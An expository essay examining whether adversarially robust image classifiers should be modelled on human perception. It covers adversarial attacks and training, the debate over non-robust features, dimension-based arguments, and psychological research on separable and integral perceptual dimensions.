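# Should robust neural networks be modelled on human perception?

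## What do robustness, invariance and disentanglement mean?

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong although a person would not. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person the two pictures look the same.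 *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people find no meaningful structure in the added pattern even when it is magnified enough to see.

Many researchers conclude that such networks rely on the wrong features and should learn the features people use. This conclusion has three versions, which differ in strength. The correlation claim is that networks which resemble people more are also more robust. The causal claim is that building human-like features into a network makes it more robust. The necessity claim is that no network can be robust without human-like features.

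These claims need different evidence. A survey of existing networks could support the correlation claim. Testing the causal claim requires changing a network's features, holding the rest fixed as far as possible, and measuring what happens. A single robust network that works quite unlike human vision would refute the necessity claim but not the causal claim.

### Robustness

To measure robustness against an attacker, researchers first fix a threat model, the set Δ of changes the attacker may make. Usually Δ contains every perturbation δ whose size, in some norm, is at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed limits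 and an attacker who knows the network completely. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, its ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Finding a damaging perturbation is then an optimisation problem. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss L (a number that grows as the output gets more wrong) with respect to the pixels, which shows the direction to move each pixel to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes the input x in a single step to x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back into the allowed set after each one.

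Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up. For a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an attack that changes each input by ε shifts the output by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with ε = 0.007 the shift is about 1,050 times the average weight. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

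Adversarial training puts this search inside the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack on image x with correct label y. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats with the updated network. On CIFAR-10, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. Training against the one-step attack cut the error rate on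 attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers report the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation in Δ can make the network misclassify a given image. Croce and colleagues describe this bound as often far too pessimistic.

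*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used a new test, AutoAttack, to show how loose the upper bound can be. AutoAttack runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a method that needs no gradients and only queries the network. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

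In one of Croce and Hein's examples, a defended network produced outputs so large that the gradient came out as zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the network's decisions, so PGD's earlier failure had not shown that the network was robust. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but it too gives only an upper bound on robustness.

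*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of them scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, while the averages are 87.49% and 53.44%. So even the best defence fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, though the changes are supposed not to matter to people. The models are also less accurate on unaltered images, scoring on average 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

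Two other kinds of robustness involve no attacker. Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression, averaged over types and severities of damage. People can usually see the damage and still recognise the object. Distribution-shift robustness is accuracy on images from a different source than the training images, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. It matters which kind an experiment measured, because training with random noise does not necessarily help against an attacker, as the MNIST result shows.

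### Robust relative to whom?

A network that gives every image the same label is immune to every perturbation, but it is useless. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, therefore split robustness into two requirements: the outputs must be correct, and they must stay the same under irrelevant changes to the input. Nanda and colleagues point out that nearly all research on robustness uses a human, usually implicitly, as the reference for deciding which changes are irrelevant.

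Which changes to an image count as irrelevant depends on the reference perceiver. For a reference perceiver m and an image x, the irrelevant changes are those that produce an image x′ with m(x′) = m(x), or nearly so. The reference may be a person, but the definition works just as well with another neural network, which will have a different set of irrelevant changes.

The norm-bounded threat model is a crude stand-in for a human reference. Mądry and colleagues chose their allowed set to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and called for more comprehensive notions of it. The set excludes many changes that people ignore, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel, which can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for general robustness. They also list alternatives that researchers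 have tried in order to get closer to human perception, including rotations and colour changes.

Adversarial examples can be defined without reference to people, but deciding what counts as a mistake usually still depends on human perception. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. It argues that defining them by deviation from human output would rule out adversarial examples for humans, when their existence is an empirical question. That seems right, but a mistake requires a correct answer, and a perturbed photograph is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene. Researchers keep the original label, usually on the grounds that people would see no difference.

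The correlation claim is therefore partly true by construction. If people choose a threat model because it contains changes they ignore, a more robust network will necessarily agree with them more often on the perturbed images. It is still an open question whether the network also uses the features people use, or agrees with them about changes outside the threat model.

### Invariance, equivariance and disentanglement

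The claims about human-like features usually concern two properties, invariance and disentanglement. Both describe what happens to a network's internal code for an image x when something in the scene changes. Let g be such a change, such as moving an object to the right, and let gx be the image after it. Mathematicians treat the possible changes as a group, meaning that one can carry them out one after another and undo each of them.

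A code f is invariant to these changes if f(gx) = f(x). It is equivariant if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is a transformation of the code that depends only on g. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, note that applying an invariant map after an equivariant one gives an invariant result, and that this combination is common in machine learning. For example, when a picture shifts, the pattern of activity in a convolutional layer shifts too, and later stages can then discard the position.

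Disentanglement adds a condition on ρ. Suppose the changes fall into independent kinds, such as changes of position and colour, so that the group is a product G₁ × … × G_K. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) sets out the linear version of the definition. In this version, the code is disentangled if its space divides into subspaces Z₁, …, Z_K and a change of kind k acts only on Zₖ, through a transformation ρₖ.

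As a toy example, suppose a cup in a picture varies only in horizontal position p and hue h. The picture wraps round, so a cup leaving at the right edge comes back at the left, and p and h are both angles. Here is what three possible codes do when someone moves the cup by a or changes its hue by b.

| Code | Cup moved by a | Hue changed by b | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h | h + b | invariant to position |
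| (p + h, h) | (p + h + a, h) | (p + h + b, h + b) | equivariant but entangled |
| (p, h) | (p + a, h) | (p, h + b) | equivariant and disentangled |

The code (p + h, h) loses no information, since subtracting its entries recovers p. But changing the hue changes both entries, and no part of the code represents position alone. In (p, h), changing either factor changes only its own entry. The linear version represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so each ρₖ rotates one pair of numbers. The subspace for position therefore has two dimensions. The symmetry-based definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) allows subspaces of one or more dimensions, so disentanglement does not require a single unit for each factor.

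Under an older, statistical definition, a code is disentangled if it recovers factors whose probability distributions are independent. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) contrasts this definition with the symmetry-based one. The two can give different results for the same factors. In photographs of fruit, shape and colour are not independent, because most bananas are yellow, but they can still count as separate factors under the symmetry-based definition because a banana's colour can be changed without changing its shape.

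The code h in the table shows why invariance and disentanglement are separate goals. It is perfectly invariant to position, so nobody can work out from it where the cup is. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, say the central difference is the "preservation of information", because an invariant feature discards a factor, while a disentangled code keeps it separate from the others. They preferred disentanglement because it is often hard to know in advance which factors a task will need, and the same features may have to serve several tasks. For example, a robot arm can use the position entry that a cup classifier can ignore. They also expected codes that separate the factors to be much more robust to the complex variation in natural data, which is an early form of the causal claim.

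In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, "robust" means invariant to geometric transformations and to adjustments of contrast and brightness. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann took the growing invariance of the primate visual system as their model and trained a CIFAR-10 network to give similar internal responses to copies of the same image altered in these ways. Invariance rose in all but the last layer, and test accuracy was 92.2%, against 91.5% without the added objective. The experiment showed that a network can be given a brain-inspired property without losing accuracy, but it included no adversarial attacks.

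Adversarial robustness concerns every δ in a small ball of pixel changes, whereas invariance and disentanglement concern every g in a group of changes to the scene. Moving a cup across the picture takes the image far outside the ball, and the pattern that made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon corresponds to no movement or recolouring of a panda. A code could satisfy the definition of disentanglement exactly on all pictures of cups and still go badly wrong on a picture with an adversarial pattern added. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network with layers that are roughly equivariant to shifts, and it still misclassified the panda. The causal claim therefore needs a further premise linking the two sets of changes.

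### Comparing a network with a person

The usual biological model for these properties is the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas from V1 through V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT) that supports object recognition. Higgins and colleagues describe a traditional view in which later areas progressively discard information about position, size and lighting. A rival view is that these areas keep the information but reorganize it into a more orderly form, a process neuroscientists call untangling.

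Researchers compare networks with people or brains in three main ways. In measures of internal similarity, they test whether pairs of images with similar representations in the network also produce similar brain activity or are judged similar by people. The degree of match is called representational alignment, where "alignment" does not refer to human values. In neural prediction, they use the network's activations to predict the recorded responses of neurons, and measure how much of the variation in those responses the predictions explain. In behavioural comparison, they give people and networks the same images and check whether they make the same choices, including the same errors.

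Even two networks with very similar internal representations may not share the same invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained two copies of the same network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The pair scored 0.967 on a standard similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then constructed images that one network represented almost identically to the originals, and measured how similar the other network's representations of the two sets were. The scores fell to 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other, but stayed at about 0.93 to 0.94 for a pair of adversarially trained networks. The standard index had compared responses to ordinary images only, and finding out which changes don't affect a network's representations requires altering the images.

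## Why would human-like features be more robust?

The causal claim needs some reason to expect that the features people use will hold up under small pixel changes. The best-known reason is that networks, unlike people, rely on cues that predict labels well but that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. A newer argument is geometric. If the range of images a network accepts as, say, a cat is far wider than the range people accept, then any picture of something else probably lies close to an image the network calls a cat. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also offer an information-theoretic argument about networks whose representations match those of people.

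### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the argument about cues its standard form. They consider a task with two classes, so that the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. How furry an image looks could be a feature. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

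E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation is still at least γ after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to every image:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on unperturbed inputs, but under attack that correlation falls below zero. Ordinary training does not distinguish these features from robust ones, since the loss depends only on how well the features predict the labels.

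Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already built a model of this situation simple enough to work by hand. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With p = 0.9, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is nearly useless, because its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.02y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

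If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.04, they can move the average from 0.02y to −0.02y. That is two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 90% with or without the attack.

A classifier that combines both kinds of feature is still vulnerable. The most accurate rule possible in this example weighs the strong feature against the average of the weak ones. It is right 98.8% of the time, but only about 6.7% of the time when the attacker shifts the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier that is wrong on a share e of ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p) against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η. With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 9% accurate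 under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, which comes from the data distribution itself. This is one possible explanation of why the robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison were less accurate on unaltered images.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to features that correlated only weakly with the label. When they used only the better-correlated features, ordinary training produced a robust classifier, and each batch of features they then added raised accuracy but lowered robustness. The trade-off is not universal, since Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

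### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by first trying to remove them. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, then rebuilt every training image to keep mainly the features this robust network used. For each image x, they started from another, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels until it produced similar activations to x in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the rebuilt image x's label. Anything left over from the starting image was unrelated to that label, so a new network could not learn to rely on it.

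They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they rebuilt the images from the features of an ordinary network. The limits ε below are in the ℓ2 norm. A limit of 0.5 lets an attack change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.009 each.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
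|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images made ordinary training produce a partly robust network. This directly supports a causal link between the features available to a network and its robustness. The effect also appeared when the new network had a different design from the one that supplied the features, and stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by at most 2%. But at ε = 0.5 the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the rebuilt images and real ones.

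They also tried the reverse, training networks on fragile features alone. They perturbed each training image, within ε = 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then labelled it as that class. In one set, they picked the targets at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule that labelled every cat as a deer, for instance, so all the images look mislabelled to a person. Networks trained on the random-target set still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, and those trained on the fixed-rule set classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

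The fixed-rule result is stronger evidence, although the accuracy is lower. A network that had learned from the visible cats would label the cats in the test set "deer" and score close to zero. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

The same idea would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make a fixed-rule training set, then trained five other network designs on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set.

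### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these results. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently replicated the mislabelling experiments, though researchers disagreed about what the results mean.

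The perturbations might have contained faint traces of robust features, and the new networks could have learned from those. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on real test images after training on the random-target set, so robust features may account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule set, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

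Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on unmodified images that were all mislabelled still generalised to the original test set, so the effect does not require adversarial perturbations. Wallace sees the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the result and explain it in the same way as their own. A moderately accurate model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that error learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it on real frog pictures. If this is right, Wallace's result shows that wrong labels can carry information about real features, and it does not undermine the claim that fragile features exist.

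Nakkiran (2019) raised the most serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His method pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while requiring that ten others, trained separately on the same task, still label it correctly. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but caused the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The new network scored 2.5% on the original labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from what people can see in the pictures and not from the perturbations.

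Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. Black pixels have values of about −1 and white pixels about +1, so a simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image even when an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, wrong labels included, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting.

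Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing overfitting and other faults would therefore not eliminate them all. This is a fair defence, but it narrows the argument. If a network learned only features that people use, an attacker could no longer exploit fragile features, but might still exploit faults in how the network fits the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has units.

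The definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh mixed a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part doesn't help with prediction. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features by this definition. The fixed-rule experiment does rule out Goh's mixtures, because an attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part. The robust part would stay tied to the wrong label, and the trained network would fail on real images. The case for useful, fragile features in photographs therefore rests on that experiment more than on the definition.

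### The dimension argument

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole set of images that a network accepts as belonging to a class, however strange they look. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c. For images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }

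where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample from the set, they start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels step by step to raise p(c | x), stopping when it passes p₀.

Their main measure of the set's size is the participation ratio, which estimates in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

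(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this gives k. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a second has the other 10%, it gives about 1.2.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Its set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude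 that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

To connect dimension with fragility, they model the accepted set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre, and calculate how far a random image x lies from it:

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions and cannot reduce this difference there, so each of those directions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. The second term covers the other d directions and is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough. For D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. In a numerical example with fixed limits on the radii, the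 total fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but it doesn't account for how small real attacks are. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of at most about 3, far less than 50. The flat ellipsoid is also a rough model of the accepted set. If a network is very confident about an image, a small enough change in any direction leaves it confident, so strictly speaking the set has all D dimensions for every network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions.

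The main evidence is therefore a test on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from zero upwards. As Salvatore and colleagues had predicted, the more robust networks had sets that were lower-dimensional and further from random images. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In a few classes, the most robust networks produced samples that people can recognise. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But the most robust networks' sets still averaged about 250 dimensions, far more than the photographs.

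### Gaps in the dimension argument

Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the full set of images that people would confidently recognise. They used the photographs in a dataset, CIFAR-10, as a stand-in, and the figures of 10 and 20 describe those photographs. People also recognise horses in cartoons, silhouettes and grainy video, which are rare in CIFAR-10, so the set of images people accept is larger than the set of photographs by an unknown amount. For the networks, the researchers also searched outwards from random noise for anything the network would accept, and a fair comparison would need a similar search for images that people accept. People would surely reject most of the noise that a standard network classifies as a cat, so a real gap very likely exists, but its size is uncertain.

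Starting from noise also links the measurements. If a tiny change is enough for a network to classify a noise image as a cat, the resulting sample is still almost entirely noise, which varies in nearly every direction. A short distance to the set of images classified as cats will then produce a high participation ratio almost automatically. Distance is also closely related to robustness, since a network resists attack when the nearest image it gets wrong is far away. Distance, participation ratio and robustness could therefore be correlated across networks without dimension being the cause.

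The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational, so it cannot establish that reducing the dimension of a network's accepted sets makes the network more robust. None of the developers set out to reduce dimension, and most used some form of adversarial training, which could have made the networks robust and reduced the dimension as a side effect. A more direct test would be to reduce the dimension without using adversarial examples and then measure the network's robust accuracy.

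Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness is impossible unless the dimensions of the machine's and the human's accepted sets match. This is false as a general rule, and Nakkiran's black and white images are a counterexample. A classifier that checks only whether the average pixel is bright or dark classifies them perfectly and withstands very large changes. Yet it accepts any bright enough image as "white", whatever pattern the pixels form, so its accepted set spreads over nearly all 3,072 dimensions. The claim may still hold for natural photographs, since telling cats from dogs takes far more than average brightness. But one of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so substantial robustness is possible at dimensions far from those of photographs.

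Lower dimension doesn't imply human-like features either. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each network's accepted set with those in photographs of the same class. Even for the most robust networks, the match was only slightly better than chance.

### Dropping fragile features or copying people?

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process", but their own theory uses very little information about people. They analyse a task with two classes, both normally distributed, with opposite means and the same covariance. Ordinary training puts great weight on directions in which the data vary little, because even a small difference there is informative, and an attacker can exploit those directions with the smallest perturbations. Adversarial training makes the classifier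 rely less on those directions by making it behave as if the data were noisier in every direction. The only information about people that adversarial training uses here is the choice of norm and of ε.

The toy model also doesn't require the strong feature to be one that people use. The feature survives the attack because its size is 1 and the attacker can move it by only 0.04. A pattern that people never notice would survive too if it were large enough compared with ε. Tsipras and colleagues do expect robust networks to match human vision better than ordinary ones, but their reason is that researchers chose perturbations people ignore, which is true by construction.

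Giving up fragile features can also reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that these features predict labels in new natural images, so they are not flukes of one training set, and suggests that people may miss them because of limited acuity. Tsipras and colleagues also suggest that such features may be why networks beat people on some benchmarks. Where no attacker is likely, restricting a network to human-like features could lower its accuracy without any benefit. Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting such features means giving up on aligning machine vision with human vision, but this only matters to someone who already wants that alignment for its own sake.

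The arguments therefore give a good reason to stop networks from relying on brittle features, but a much weaker reason to copy human processing. Adversarial training already suppresses brittle features, and the only human data it uses is the labels. Copying human perception would be worthwhile only if it added something more, most obviously robustness to changes outside the threat model, such as a new viewpoint or unusual lighting. Whether it could add that depends on whether human perception relies on features that stay stable under such changes.

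## Do people perceive objects along separate, invariant dimensions?

Proposals to copy human vision often assume that people see an object as a set of separate, or disentangled, properties, such as shape, colour and position, and that they recognise it from any viewpoint. If people perceive these properties separately, changing one should not slow their judgements of another. If recognition is invariant to viewpoint, turning an object should not make it slower or harder to recognise.

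### Judging one property while another varies

*The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (Burns, 2014) traces the standard test of whether people perceive properties separately to a 1970 paper by the psychologists Garner and Felfoldy. People sort pictures into two groups as fast as they can, using one property and ignoring another. For example, they might sort colour patches by brightness (light or dark) and ignore saturation (pale or vivid). The task has three versions and two typical patterns of results.

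| Task | Patches | Sorting time, separable properties | Sorting time, integral properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | light pale, dark pale | baseline | baseline |
| Correlated | light pale, dark vivid | same as baseline | faster |
| Filtering | all four combinations | same as baseline | slower |

Psychologists call two properties separable if people can attend to either one alone, and integral if they cannot. The slowing in the filtering task, known as Garner interference, suggests that people take in the irrelevant property even when they try to ignore it. Lin and Little's *Further tests of sequence-sensitive models in a modified garner task* lists two separable pairs: the size and shape of an object, and the location and orientation of a line. Brightness and saturation are the usual integral pair. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* (1988) presents six experiments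 as evidence that the pitch and loudness of a sound are also integral.

Whether a dimension is separable or integral depends on which other dimension it is paired with. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) point out in *REFRESH* that hue is separable from size but integral with saturation. Some pairs are hard to classify. According to *The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive*, experiments have given conflicting results on whether people can judge a face's identity without interference from its expression, and the outcome depends on the task and on experience.

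Garner interference could arise simply because the filtering task uses four pictures and the control task only two. In a random order, a picture follows itself half the time in the control task but only a quarter of the time in the filtering task, and people respond faster to repeats. In the control task, they can also ignore brightness and press the same key as before when the patch repeats, and the other key when it changes. Little, Wang and Nosofsky blocked this shortcut in 2016 by using more values of the relevant property. Changes in the irrelevant property still affected responses to integral pairs. Lin and Little then ran four similar experiments with separable pairs and found no such effect, so the distinction between integral and separable pairs is probably not just a product of the shortcut.

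### How differences add up

Judgements of similarity also distinguish the two kinds of pair. Suppose two objects differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another. If the dimensions are separable, people's judgements tend to follow the city-block rule, which adds the differences:

3 + 4 = 7

If the dimensions are integral, the judgements are closer to the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance:

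√(3² + 4²) = 5

Under the city-block rule, the distance between two objects depends on the axes used to describe them. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the differences between the same two objects to about 4.95 and 0.71. The Euclidean distance is still 5, but the city-block distance falls from 7 to about 5.66. A good fit to the city-block rule is therefore evidence that people compare objects along particular axes, which is close to what disentanglement requires, whereas a good fit to the Euclidean rule does not favour any set of axes. According to Burns, Roger Shepard noticed a matching difference in language in 1964. People describe differences between objects with separable dimensions in terms of those dimensions, but may call one colour "warmer" or "deeper" than another without mentioning hue or saturation.

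Hyman and Well's 1968 experiment in *Perceptual separability and spatial models* tested whether the rule depends on the properties themselves or on how people see them. Eight people placed cards nearer to or further from a reference card according to how similar they looked. Hyman and Well scored the results so that perfectly Euclidean judgements scored 0 and perfectly city-block judgements scored 4. When each card had one patch that varied in both brightness and saturation, the median score was 0.9. When one patch varied only in brightness and another only in saturation, the score was 4.0. So people can treat the same two properties as integral or separable, depending on the layout.

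Some of the adding may have been deliberate arithmetic. One participant numbered the sizes and tilts of a set of circles from 1 to 4 and counted the steps between them. To make counting harder, Hyman and Well ran a second experiment in which 12 people never saw more than three cards at once. The scores were 0.4 for single patches and 2.7 for split patches, so the difference remained but was smaller.

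The two rules are the ends of a continuum given by the formula (3^r + 4^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 is city-block distance and r = 2 is Euclidean distance. Setting r = 1.5 gives about 5.58. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, note that a value of r between 1 and 2 best fits many supposedly integral pairs of dimensions. For separable dimensions, even the city-block rule can fail. Sanborn and colleagues describe cases in which object C matches A on one dimension and B on the other, and people judge C very close to both but A and B far apart. No distance measure allows this, because the direct distance from A to B cannot exceed the distance through C. One explanation is that people switch attention to whichever dimension matches.

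A code can be disentangled under the symmetry-based definition even if some pairs of dimensions are integral, since colour as a whole could be one part of the code, separate from size but with no fixed axes of its own. But this separation is much coarser than having one entry each for hue, saturation and brightness.

### Learning to separate dimensions

Children separate dimensions less than adults do. When people are free to group objects that vary in size and colour as they like, young children tend to put together objects that are similar overall, while adults nearly always group those that match on one dimension. Sanborn and colleagues report that this change with age is gradual, and that colour experts separate the dimensions of colour more than other people do.

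Training can have a similar effect. Blunden and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstone and Steyvers, who blended photographs of four faces so that the blends varied along two arbitrary axes. People first learned to sort the blends by their position on one axis. They then learned a new rule, which either used the other axis or cut diagonally across both. They did better when the new rule used the other axis, as one would expect if training had taught them to separate the two axes. Other researchers found no such effect with abstract blobs, though one group found it when training began with the easiest examples and gradually became harder.

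People also differ in whether they process the two axes of these blended faces separately. Blunden and colleagues tested this by measuring how quickly 16 people classified such faces and analysing each person's full distribution of response times. Some people pooled the information from both axes into a single process, while others processed the axes separately. Averaging over such a group could suggest a moderate degree of integrality that few of its members have.

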